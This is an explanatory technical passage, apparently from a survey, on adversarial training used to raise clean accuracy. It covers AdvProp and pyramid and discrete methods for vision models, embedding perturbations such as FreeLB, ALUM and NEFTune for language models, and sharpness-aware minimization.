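It is also doubtful that the benefit comes from the separate means and standard deviations. In the numerical example, if all four pictures share the mean of 4 and the standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, but the clean pictures get a scale of $\sqrt{10}$ and an offset of 3 and the adversarial ones get the same scale and an offset of −3, both pairs become −1 and 1, as if each had its own statistics. Separate scales and offsets can therefore have the same effect.

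Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested this on a ResNet-50. The network's accuracy under attack collapsed during training when clean and adversarial images shared everything. It matched AdvProp's, at over 34%, when they shared statistics but had separate scales and offsets. The researchers then tried layer normalization, which standardizes each image separately and so never mixes clean and adversarial values. If the mismatch hypothesis were right, this should have worked without any separate parts, but the network matched AdvProp's robustness only when it had separate scales and offsets.

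Those experiments mainly concerned accuracy under attack. The better evidence on clean accuracy comes from the same researchers' work on ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them much as a language model processes words. Ordinary training gave 82.64%, while training on both clean and adversarial pictures with all parameters shared gave 82.37%. Using separate scales and offsets for each kind of picture raised this to 83.63%. Using a separate class token, an extra learned input of 768 numbers in a network of 86 million parameters, gave 83.56%, or 83.76% when the adversarial loss had slightly more weight than the clean loss. So the network seems to need some indication of which kind of picture it is processing, but very few separate parameters.

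Zhang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, likewise found that separate statistics matter less than separate scales and offsets, and that the gap between clean and adversarial pictures is "not very large". *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), however, found that in a related case, where simple and complex augmentations each have their own layers, separating either the statistics or the scales and offsets was enough, though separating both worked best.

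The extra pictures may not have to be adversarial. In *Easy Batch Normalization*, Asadulaev, Panfilov and Filchenkov (2022) reversed the attack, perturbing each picture to make it easier to classify, and ran the easy pictures through the auxiliary layers. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 93.81% with easy pictures and 93.62% with AdvProp, averaged over three runs. The difference is 19 pictures in 10,000, and it was even smaller for a ResNet-50. The main results don't include a network trained only on clean pictures, so it is unclear how much either method helped. The experiment still weakens the assumption that AdvProp works because its examples are hard.

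### The cost of AdvProp

AdvProp needs far more computation than the training it competes with. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, counted the gradient computations. Ordinary training needs one per picture in each epoch. AdvProp with $K$ attack steps needs $K$ for the attack, one for the adversarial picture and one for the clean picture:

$$\text{cost}=(K+2)\,N$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures. With the usual five steps, that is seven times the cost of ordinary training. Mei and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 with several budgets of computation:

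| Training | Epochs | Relative cost | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 105 | 1 | 76.2% |
| AdvProp, five attack steps | 105 | 7 | 77.0% |
| AdvProp, five attack steps | 15 | 1 | 66.8% |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 105 | 3 | 77.5% |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 35 | 1 | 73.9% |
| Fast AdvProp | 87 | 1 | 76.5% |

With equal computation, the original method is much worse than ordinary training. This comparison is a little unfair to it, because 15 epochs are too few for any ResNet-50. A better test of the original claim would give ordinary training seven times the computation, but neither Mei and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report such a test. *ResNet strikes back* (Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou, 2021) provides some indirect evidence of what the result might be. Its unmodified ResNet-50 reached 80.4% after 600 epochs with heavier augmentation, a different optimizer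 and no adversarial examples. That run had less than six times as many epochs as the ordinary run in the table, and it gained about four points, compared with at most 1.3 for AdvProp.

Fast AdvProp reduces training compute by attacking only a fifth of each batch, taking a single attack step, and reusing that step's gradient computation to update the weights. An epoch then takes 1.2 times as much compute as in standard training, and training for 87 epochs instead of 105 cancels the increase.

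At first, the network classified 88.0% of its adversarial training pictures correctly but only 73.3% of the clean ones. This was another case of the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had found. The information leaked through batch normalization, because the attack and the training step used the same batch and therefore related statistics. Mei and colleagues stopped the leak by shuffling the adversarial pictures among processors. They also had to rebalance the weights of the different pictures and the learning speeds of the different layers. Without these two corrections, the gain in clean accuracy disappeared.

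Fast AdvProp raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 but did not raise it on ResNet-101. Clean accuracy stayed about the same when Fast AdvProp was combined with Mixup or CutMix, augmentations that blend images or paste part of one into another. Object detection accuracy also stayed about the same. Corruption robustness improved more reliably, with mean corruption error falling by 2.1 to 3.0 points on the three ResNets. Fast AdvProp is the only method in this line of work with a properly compute-matched baseline, and its effect on clean accuracy is close to zero.

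### Pyramid adversarial training

Vision transformers began to overtake convolutional networks on ImageNet around 2021. They normally use layer normalization, so AdvProp does not transfer to them directly. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied AdvProp to a ViT-B/16 in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, and accuracy fell from 79.91% to 79.54%. With Fast AdvProp, it was 79.02%.

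Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the attack instead. If an adversary may change every pixel freely and by a lot, it can destroy the object in the picture. Brightening a picture also changes every pixel by a lot, but the object stays recognizable because the change has a simple structure. Their attack combines large, simple changes with small, detailed ones:

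$$x_{\text{adv}}=\operatorname{clip}\big(x+20\,\delta_{32}+10\,\delta_{16}+\delta_{1}\big)$$

The perturbation $\delta_{32}$ has a single value within each block of 32 by 32 pixels, $\delta_{16}$ has a single value within each block of 16 by 16, and $\delta_1$ can differ at every pixel. Each $\delta$ is limited to 6 on the scale of 0 to 255. Multiplication then lets the adversary shift a 32 by 32 block by up to 120 and a 16 by 16 block by up to 60, but add only 6 more at any single pixel. The clipping keeps the result within the normal range of pixel values.

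Adversarial training with pyramid-structured perturbations raised the clean accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 79.92% to 81.71% and cut its mean corruption error from 52.46 to 44.99. Training with an ordinary pixel attack raised accuracy to only 80.42%. Training with random perturbations that had the same pyramid structure raised it to 80.06%, so most of the gain depended on an adversary choosing the perturbation, unlike in the experiment with easy pictures.

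The gain also depended on dropout. Researchers commonly turned dropout off for the adversarial pictures, so these updated the whole network while each clean picture updated a random part of it. With the pyramid attack, this gave 79.43%, worse than no adversarial training. Herrmann and colleagues got their 81.71% by switching off the same units for a picture and its adversarial version. This change, one of the most effective for vision transformers, treated the two versions more alike, whereas AdvProp had treated them more differently.

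The effect of adversarial training again depended on model capacity. An ordinary pixel attack lowered the accuracy of a very small vision transformer from 64.27% to 62.78% when combined with strong random augmentation, but raised it from 63.58% to 64.66% when the augmentation was weak. A small network can apparently handle only a limited amount of distortion, whether it comes from augmentation or an attack. The pyramid attack improved accuracy at both augmentation levels.

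### Discrete adversarial training

Mao and colleagues noted that adversarial training often improves the accuracy of language models, and thought this might be because text is discrete. A person could make an adversarial misspelling by mistake, but no camera produces adversarial pixel noise. They therefore tried to make images more like text.

Discrete adversarial training uses VQGAN, an image generator. VQGAN's encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, each vector is replaced with the nearest of 16,384 entries in a codebook of visual patterns, and the decoder turns the result back into a picture. Each training picture goes through VQGAN once, and the classifier's loss on the reconstruction gives a gradient. The method multiplies that gradient by a small factor, $\alpha$, adds it to the original picture, and runs the sum through VQGAN again. The perturbation changes which codebook entries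 VQGAN selects, so the second reconstruction differs from the original in its visual patterns and contains less pixel noise. The classifier then trains on this second reconstruction.

To save computation, the method computes the gradient as if the reconstruction were identical to the original, which avoids backpropagating through VQGAN. It still needs two passes through a large generator for each image. Mao and colleagues kept the baselines' training settings unchanged, so the baselines did not get extra computation.

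Training on discrete adversarial examples raised clean accuracy from 76.13% to 76.52% on ResNet-50 and from 79.91% to 81.46% on ViT-B/16. Pyramid training did slightly better on ViT-B/16, at 81.68%. Mao and colleagues explained the gains from their discrete examples with the mismatch hypothesis. In a ResNet-50, the batch statistics of these examples had a correlation of about 0.95 with those of clean images, which was higher than the correlation for ordinary adversarial examples.

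Much of the gain in clean accuracy may come from VQGAN's reconstructions, which act as an unusual kind of augmentation, rather than from the attacks. In a control with $\alpha=0$, VQGAN reconstructs the picture without an attack. Networks trained this way still had high clean accuracy but the lowest robustness, and on ResNet-50 the strongest attacks reduced accuracy on both ordinary and unusual pictures. The quality of the reconstructions also matters. When Mao and colleagues substituted the less accurate image coder from DALL-E, an early image generator by OpenAI, ResNet-50 scored 75.23%, below its baseline.

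### Smaller gains on stronger baselines

Pyramid training has the largest gains in this line of work, and like AdvProp it can take up to seven times as much computation as ordinary training. According to Herrmann and colleagues, training ViT-B/16 for longer without adversarial examples does not improve it, which would mean that extra computation alone cannot explain their result. However, a better training recipe can explain it. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 with almost the same architecture and no adversarial examples, and it scored 82.64%, compared with the 81.71% that Herrmann and colleagues reached with adversarial examples on images of the same size.

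Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, reduced the method's computation by learning one pyramid pattern for the whole dataset instead of a new one for each image. They tested it with two augmentation settings, one of which gave a much stronger baseline. The table lists their results alongside others for vision transformers.

| Method and setting | Baseline | With adversarial examples | Gain |
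|---|---|---|---|
| Universal pyramid, weaker baseline (Chiang and colleagues) | 72.90% | 74.87% | 1.97 |
| Universal pyramid, stronger baseline (Chiang and colleagues) | 79.84% | 80.28% | 0.44 |
| Pyramid (Herrmann and colleagues) | 79.92% | 81.71% | 1.79 |
| Pyramid, stronger recipe (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 82.64% | 83.14% | 0.50 |
| Pyramid, pre-training on ImageNet-21K (Herrmann and colleagues) | 84.42% | 85.35% | 0.93 |
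| Discrete, ViT-B/16 (Mao and colleagues) | 79.91% | 81.46% | 1.55 |
| Discrete, masked autoencoder (Mao and colleagues) | 86.90% | 87.02% | 0.12 |

Among the networks trained without extra data, each method gained less where the baseline was stronger. This is partly because a network with fewer errors has fewer left to correct, but the gains shrink much faster than the errors do. The pattern is consistent with adversarial examples acting as a regularizer, which helps less once other techniques have reduced overfitting. This view also fits the results of Rebuffi and colleagues' method, which uses a separate class token and gained 1.1 points on ImageNet but 2.4 on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset on which a vision transformer without pre-training overfits badly. The row for ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of labelled pictures, is an exception to the pattern and shows that more data does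 not entirely remove the benefit.

### Vision recipes in 2025 and 2026

The last row of the table also shows the method that was replacing adversarial examples by 2022, the masked autoencoder. It first learns without labels, by reconstructing images with most of their patches missing, and then learns to classify. It reached 86.90% accuracy, 1.4 points above AdvProp's best result, without extra data or adversarial examples but with a much larger network.

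Leading vision models have since moved to pre-training on far larger collections of images. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, mainly by producing consistent outputs for different crops of the same picture. Google's SigLIP 2 (2025) learned to match web images with their captions, and also to write captions and predict masked patches. Neither published recipe uses adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy. Practice in 2026 is less certain, because the companies with the strongest models disclose little about how they train the parts that process images.

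The extra computation probably explains much of the change. When a developer has billions of images and trains on each only a few times, overfitting is a minor problem, and the developer could instead use the computation for a five-step attack to train on seven times as many clean images.

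## Adversarial perturbations of word embeddings in language models

Mao and colleagues tried to make images more like text because adversarial training often makes language models more accurate. Most of those gains came from a method in which the adversary changes the vectors that represent words inside the model, rather than the words themselves.

Attacks on the text itself are slow and can change its meaning. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence with $m$ words and $n$ possible replacements for each has $(n+1)^m$ versions. With 20 words and five replacements each, that is about 3.7 quadrillion. If an attack replaces "superb" with "passable" in a film review, the label "positive" may no longer be right.

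A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. This vector, called the token's embedding, has 768 entries in BERT-base, a 2018 Google model. The entries can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the gradient methods used on images also work on embeddings. The altered vectors normally fall between those in the table, so the perturbed input doesn't correspond to any sentence. Perturbing embeddings is therefore a poor model of a real attack, since attackers can only type words, but it is still useful for improving accuracy.

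### Text classification in 2016

Takeru Miyato, Andrew Dai and Ian Goodfellow introduced the method in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016). They trained a recurrent network first to predict the next word and then to classify text. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, adversarial training cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. Virtual adversarial training, which also used unlabelled reviews, cut it to 5.91%. Random perturbations on the same reviews cut it to 6.78%, so more than half of virtual adversarial training's gain came from choosing the worst direction.

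Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow rescaled the word embeddings to a fixed mean and variance before perturbing them. Otherwise, training could have made the perturbations insignificant by making all the embeddings longer. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes an embedding of length 1 by 10%, but an embedding of length 10 by only 1%.

The trained embeddings suggest why the method helped. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so a network trained to predict words gives them similar vectors. Adversarial training pushed the two vectors apart, since a small step from one towards the other should not change whether a film review is classified as positive or negative.

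### FreeLB

By 2019, the usual approach was to take a large pre-trained transformer, such as BERT or Facebook's RoBERTa, and fine-tune it on each task. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, added adversarial training to the fine-tuning stage. Their method makes better use of the computation that PGD spends on its attack. PGD takes $K$ steps to find a bad perturbation and trains only on the last one, but each step already requires a pass through the whole network, which can also supply the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB keeps those gradients:

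1. Start from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ of the sentence's embeddings $X$.
2. Run the network on $X+\delta_t$ and compute two gradients of the loss, one for the parameters and one for the perturbation.
3. Add $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to a running total, without changing the parameters yet.
4. Move the perturbation a distance $\alpha$ along its own gradient. If it exceeds the budget, scale it back.
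5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once with the total.

The update therefore uses the average gradient

$$g=\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,X+\delta_t,y)$$

This is equivalent to training on a batch $K$ times as large, with each sentence appearing in $K$ perturbed versions. The method is "free" only in comparison with PGD, since Zhu and colleagues used two or three steps, and each update therefore took two or three times as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning.

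FreeLB improved scores on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the hidden test set, it raised BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8, though the RoBERTa-large score came from an ensemble of seven models per task. On the development sets, which have public labels, single RoBERTa-large models gained the most on two of the smaller tasks. These scores are medians of five runs, except for the baselines on the two largest tasks, which come from RoBERTa's developers.

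| GLUE task | Training examples | RoBERTa-large | With FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 2.5 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 0.7 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 3.6 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 0.2 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 0.3 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

This gain seems to come from regularization, since a network with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily overfit 2,500 examples. The gain also depended on dropout, as in Herrmann and colleagues' work on images. Switching off the same units in all $K$ steps raised the CoLA score from 69.3 to 71.1.

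The baselines did not receive the same computation or tuning as FreeLB. Zhu and colleagues chose the maximum perturbation size, step size and number of steps separately for each task. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, FreeLB scored 78.8%, 1.2 points above their own RoBERTa baseline but only 0.4 above the result published by RoBERTa's developers. On the test set, a single FreeLB model beat the published result by 0.1 points.

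It is also unclear how much choosing the perturbations adversarially contributed. The first perturbation in each round is random, and Zhu and colleagues used $K=2$ for the four largest GLUE tasks they tuned, so half of every parameter update on those tasks came from random perturbations. They compared FreeLB with other adversarial methods but did not test random perturbations alone.

### SMART and DeBERTa

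SMART, which Haoming Jiang and colleagues published in 2019, used the virtual adversarial loss instead. This loss penalizes changes in the model's prediction when the embeddings move slightly, and a second penalty keeps the updated model close to its previous version. A GLUE entry that used SMART overtook T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. That entry also combined several models and trained on several tasks together, so the ranking does not show how much the penalty contributed.

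Microsoft used a related method to fine-tune DeBERTa, which set a record on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. In January 2021, a single DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9, just above the human baseline of 89.8, and an ensemble scored 90.3. Embedding lengths vary more in larger models, which makes adversarial training unstable, so Microsoft normalized the embeddings before perturbing them, a method it called scale-invariant fine-tuning. Microsoft did not publish a SuperGLUE score for the same model without this method, so how much it contributed to the record is unknown. DeBERTa also had a new attention mechanism and far more parameters than most of its rivals, and its lead over the human baseline was so small that almost any component could have accounted for it.

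### ALUM and the cost of extra training

The best-controlled evidence comes from ALUM, a method that Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied during pretraining. BERT learns by filling in words that have been hidden from it. ALUM adds a smoothness penalty to this loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\alpha\max_\delta L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),f(x;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

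Here $x$ is the embedded text, $f$ is the model's prediction and $y$ is the hidden word. The second term compares the perturbed prediction with the model's own clean prediction. Liu and colleagues found that this worked better than comparing it with $y$, because $y$ is often only one of several good answers. For example, if the hidden word in "She poured a cup of ___" was "tea", "coffee" would also be a good answer. They gave the second term ten times the weight of the ordinary loss in pretraining, and equal weight in fine-tuning.

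They trained BERT for a million steps, applying the penalty only in the last 500,000. As a control, they trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took roughly as long. With one attack step, ALUM needs three forward and two backward passes per update, while ordinary training needs one of each. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, an ALUM step takes 7/3 as much as an ordinary step. The whole run then takes as much compute as 1.67 million ordinary steps, which is close to the control's 1.6 million.

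| Test | BERT | BERT, trained longer | ALUM | Share of the gain from longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 | 48% |
| SQuAD v2.0 (F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 | 35% |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.8% | 38% |
| MNLI, new genres | 84.4% | 84.8% | 86.1% | 24% |

In SQuAD, a model must find the passage in a text that answers a question, and F1 measures the overlap with the correct passage. Version 2.0 adds questions with no answer. On version 1.1, almost half of ALUM's gain over standard BERT came from longer training alone, so comparing ALUM only with standard BERT would have wrongly attributed the whole gain to the adversarial perturbations. The remaining 1.2 points are an improvement over a baseline trained with the same compute, which AdvProp was never shown to achieve for images. ALUM's advantage was larger on a version of SQuAD with distracting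 sentences added to the text, where it scored 60.4 and the longer-trained BERT scored 56.2.

RoBERTa had already trained on about ten times as much text as this BERT. Another 100,000 ordinary training steps raised its accuracy on MNLI from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%. On the other GLUE tasks, ALUM's effect on RoBERTa-large ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 0.3. Each ALUM step takes more computation than an ordinary step, but the ordinary run gained so little that training for longer would probably not have helped.

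### Random noise in instruction tuning

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added random noise to the embeddings instead of adversarial perturbations, which takes almost no extra computation. It did this during instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and answers so that it responds helpfully instead of just continuing the text. Adding noise while fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on the Alpaca dataset raised its win rate from 29.79% to 64.69% on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges whether an answer is better than one from a reference model. The gains were 8 to 10 points on three newer datasets with stronger baselines.

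The result is odd if adversarial training works by finding the worst direction, because the effects of random noise on the loss largely cancel out. Twenty tokens with 768-dimensional embeddings have 15,360 dimensions in total, so the typical cosine between random noise and the gradient is about $1/\sqrt{15{,}360}$, or 0.008. Noise would then change the loss by less than 1% as much as an adversarial step of the same length, if both are small enough for the loss to be roughly linear.

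A more likely explanation is that the noise changed how the models wrote. NEFTune nearly tripled the average length of the Alpaca model's answers, and automatic judges tend to prefer long answers. AlpacaEval's developers later found that one GPT-4 model's win rate against itself was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it to be verbose, and they then introduced a version of the test that corrects for length. But Jain and colleagues had already found that prompting an ordinary model for longer answers recovered only part of the gain, and that Gaussian noise produced even longer answers without better scores. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same, however, so the noise probably improved style and detail more than ability.

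The developers of TRL, a widely used training library, independently reported a gain of about 25% for Mistral 7B on MT-Bench and smaller gains on synthetic chat data. MT-Bench also uses a language model as judge, so this replication is open to the same objection.

### Why accuracy rises for text and falls for images

Liu and colleagues offered two hypotheses. The first is that unlabelled text may resolve the conflict between robustness and accuracy, which earlier work had mostly studied with labelled data. This could apply to ALUM, but FreeLB improved accuracy with only labelled data, though it started from a pre-trained model. The second is that perturbing embeddings may produce more natural changes than perturbing pixels does. Earlier research on images had found that adversarial examples with natural changes improve accuracy.

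Experiments by Altinisik and colleagues count against the second hypothesis. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and compared attacks on embeddings with attacks that replace words. Replacing words produces actual text, which should be closer to natural inputs than embeddings that match no sentence. Yet on the small MR dataset, the three word-replacement methods lowered clean accuracy from 85.3% to between 83.6% and 84.6%, while PGD on the embeddings raised it to 86.6%. The researchers suggested that the replacements sometimes changed a review's meaning while training kept the old label. If so, natural-looking changes might still help when the labels are right, but the experiment provides no evidence that they do.

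The more accurate models were not always more robust. On IMDB, embedding PGD raised clean accuracy from 93.5% to 93.8%, but four word-replacement attacks succeeded against it 66.2% of the time on average, compared with 63.8% for ordinary BERT. One of the word-replacement methods cut this to 49.2% and lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy. So text shows the same conflict as images when the defence is against attacks that someone could carry out. (Altinisik and colleagues also argued that embedding PGD made individual neurons more specialized for parts of speech. Their evidence is mixed: the match improved for adjectives but fell from five words out of five to none for past-tense verbs.)

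The size of the perturbation also matters. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) tested several perturbation budgets on Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank in 77 categories. BERT-base scored 66.4% without an adversary, 72.9% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.0001, 63.0% with 0.001, and 4.4% with 0.01. Researchers working on text usually choose the budget that gives the best clean accuracy, as Miyato and colleagues did when they improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, wanted security. The contrast between text and images is therefore due in large part to researchers' different aims. Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences also leaves more overfitting to correct than training on ImageNet does.

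### Small datasets and generative models in 2026

Few people now fine-tune all of BERT's parameters. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning instead freezes a pre-trained model and trains a small number of parameters. In LoRA, the most common version, these are small matrices whose product is added to the frozen weights. Cohen and colleagues combined such methods with a single-step attack on the embeddings, and found that accuracy on clean inputs improved most when training data were scarce. With LoRA on the whole Banking77 training set, the attack raised BERT-base's accuracy only from 91.6% to 91.8%. The gain was 6.4 points with a tenth of the data, and with a twentieth, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 43.3%.

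These gains probably overstate the effect. Each adversarial batch took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as an ordinary one, and the baselines did not get the extra time. For a tenth of the data, Cohen and colleagues report the best score from their search over budgets, 72.9%, so the choice of budget may have inflated it. The baseline may also have been undertrained. A twentieth of Banking77 is about 500 questions, or 16 batches per epoch, so the LoRA parameters received only a few hundred updates. An adversary that raises the loss also produces larger gradients, which could speed up learning without improving the final model. This might explain why, on a small part of Banking77, the method added 23.6 points to a newer DeBERTa model with LoRA but only 1.3 when all the weights were trained. Cohen and colleagues instead suggest that having few trainable parameters focuses the adversarial signal.

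The results are much less consistent for models that generate text. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on 200 examples each and tested them on questions about a text. Unlike AlpacaEval, these tests compare each answer with a correct one, so a longer answer has no advantage.

| Model and test | Ordinary | NEFTune | FreeLB | SMART | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
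| Llama-3.2-1B, SQuAD (exact match) | 58.9 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SQuAD (exact match) | 58.0 | 58.1 | 53.9 | – | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TweetQA (F1) | 65.5 | 66.9 | – | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, TweetQA (F1) | 68.1 | 69.3 | 76.6 | 66.7 | 80.8 |

FreeLB lowered the score on SQuAD but raised it a great deal in its one test on TweetQA. SMART lowered two scores out of three. NEFTune never lowered a score, but its gains of 0.1 to 1.4 points are about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. Cohen and colleagues concluded that perturbing embeddings works less well for generation, and instead developed the method in the last column. In this method, GPT-5.2, a much larger model from OpenAI, writes several altered versions of each example, and training uses the one with the highest loss. The method gave the best score every time, but they did not test picking a rewrite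 at random, so the gain may come from more varied training text rather than from choosing the hardest version.

Methods that need less computation can match embedding attacks, even in the kind of model those attacks used to help. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual DeBERTa to judge whether arguments are logically valid, whatever their subject. On the English task with irrelevant sentences mixed in, a version trained with FreeLB reached 99.47% accuracy. A version trained to give the same answer to a simple argument and a more elaborate rewording of it matched that score with less computation. Their best result, 100%, came from a larger model trained with the rewording method and without FreeLB. Judging by the scores, the test had only about 190 arguments, too few to reveal small differences between the methods.

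Researchers have since also used embedding attacks to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters this way and made them much harder to trick with adversarial prompts. They reported that the models maintained their general usefulness, but did not claim an improvement.

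## Sharpness-aware minimization and adversarial perturbation of weights

The adversaries described so far change a network's input, whether pixels, characters or word embeddings, but an adversary can also change the network's weights. Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low even after the worst small change to its weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method at Google to raise accuracy on ordinary data, not to defend against attacks.

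### The objective and the algorithm

SAM looks for parameters $\theta$ whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss $L$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+v)$$

Here $v$ is a change to the weights, and the radius $\rho$ limits its length, much as the perturbation budget limits a change to an image. Foret and colleagues found $\rho = 0.05$ to be a good default.

Suppose a network has a single weight and two minima. Moving a distance $r$ from a minimum with curvature $c$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12cr^2$. The first minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, so the worst loss within 0.05 of it is $\tfrac12\times100\times0.05^2=0.125$. The second has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, so its worst loss is 0.101. The first minimum is therefore better under the ordinary training objective, but the second is better under SAM's. The second may also be better on new data if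 the loss there has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted slightly. After a shift of 0.05, the sharp minimum has a loss of 0.125 on the new data and the flat one has a loss of 0.101.

Finding the worst $v$ exactly would take too long for a large network. For small changes, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta+v)\approx L(\theta)+v\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$$

Among all changes of length $\rho$, the one that points along the gradient raises this the most:

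$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2}$$

This is the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues with an $\ell_2$ budget, applied to weights. Training then needs the gradient of $L(\theta+\hat v)$ with respect to $\theta$. Since $\hat v$ also depends on $\theta$, the exact gradient includes second derivatives of the loss. Foret and colleagues dropped those terms to save time and used

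$$g=\nabla L(\theta)\big|_{\theta+\hat v}$$

In a test on CIFAR-10, keeping the extra terms increased the test error, and the researchers could not explain why. The approximation is still under revision. For example, *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes a more faithful implementation.

Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of a batch's loss at the current weights.
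2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ along that gradient, which makes the loss worse.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

The two gradient computations make each step about twice as expensive as an ordinary one.

The sharp minimum in the example shows why SAM does not settle in a narrow valley. Suppose the weight is 0.01 from the bottom and the learning rate is 0.01. The gradient there is $100\times0.01=1$, so an ordinary update of 0.01 takes the weight to the bottom. SAM first climbs to 0.06, where the gradient is 6, and then moves the weight by 0.06 from its original position. The weight lands 0.05 beyond the bottom, and the next update moves it back to 0.05 on the original side. It then keeps alternating between these two points, where the loss is 0.125. In the flat valley, the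 same procedure brings the weight to within 0.001 of the bottom.

### Flat minima and adversarial weight perturbation

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed searching for flat minima in 1995. In 2016, Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues linked sharp minima to the poor test performance of networks trained with very large batches. A 2019 study by Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared 40 measures that might predict how well a network generalizes, and a measure based on sharpness had the highest correlation. Foret and colleagues cite this work and present SAM as a practical way to use it.

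Their other motive was a theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a network's error on new data by considering random changes to its weights. Informally, with high probability,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\le\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+v)+h\big(\|\theta\|_2^2/\rho^2\big)$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on new data and $h$ is an increasing function. The first term on the right is SAM's objective, and Foret and colleagues replaced the second with ordinary weight decay. The theorem is a motive for SAM but guarantees very little. In its full form, the second term grows with the number of weights per training example. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and ImageNet about 1.3 million training pictures, which puts that term above 1, and no error rate can exceed 1 anyway.

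SAM also closely resembles an earlier robustness method. In April 2020, six months before SAM, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, had perturbed weights to improve adversarial training. Their problem was robust overfitting. A small ResNet trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 ended up classifying 84% of attacked training pictures correctly but only 43% of attacked test pictures. With ordinary training, the gap on clean pictures is always below 10 points. They saw the robust gap widen as the loss became sharper, so they added a second adversary:

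$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|\ \text{for each layer } l$$

Each training step attacks the pictures, moves the weights by $v$ to raise the loss on the attacked batch, computes an update at that point and then subtracts $v$. Without the attack on the pictures, this is nearly SAM. The main difference is that $\gamma$ limits the change in each layer to a fraction of that layer's size, 0.5% in the main experiments. Perturbing the weights added only about 8% to the training time, since the ten-step attack on the pictures already took most of the time.

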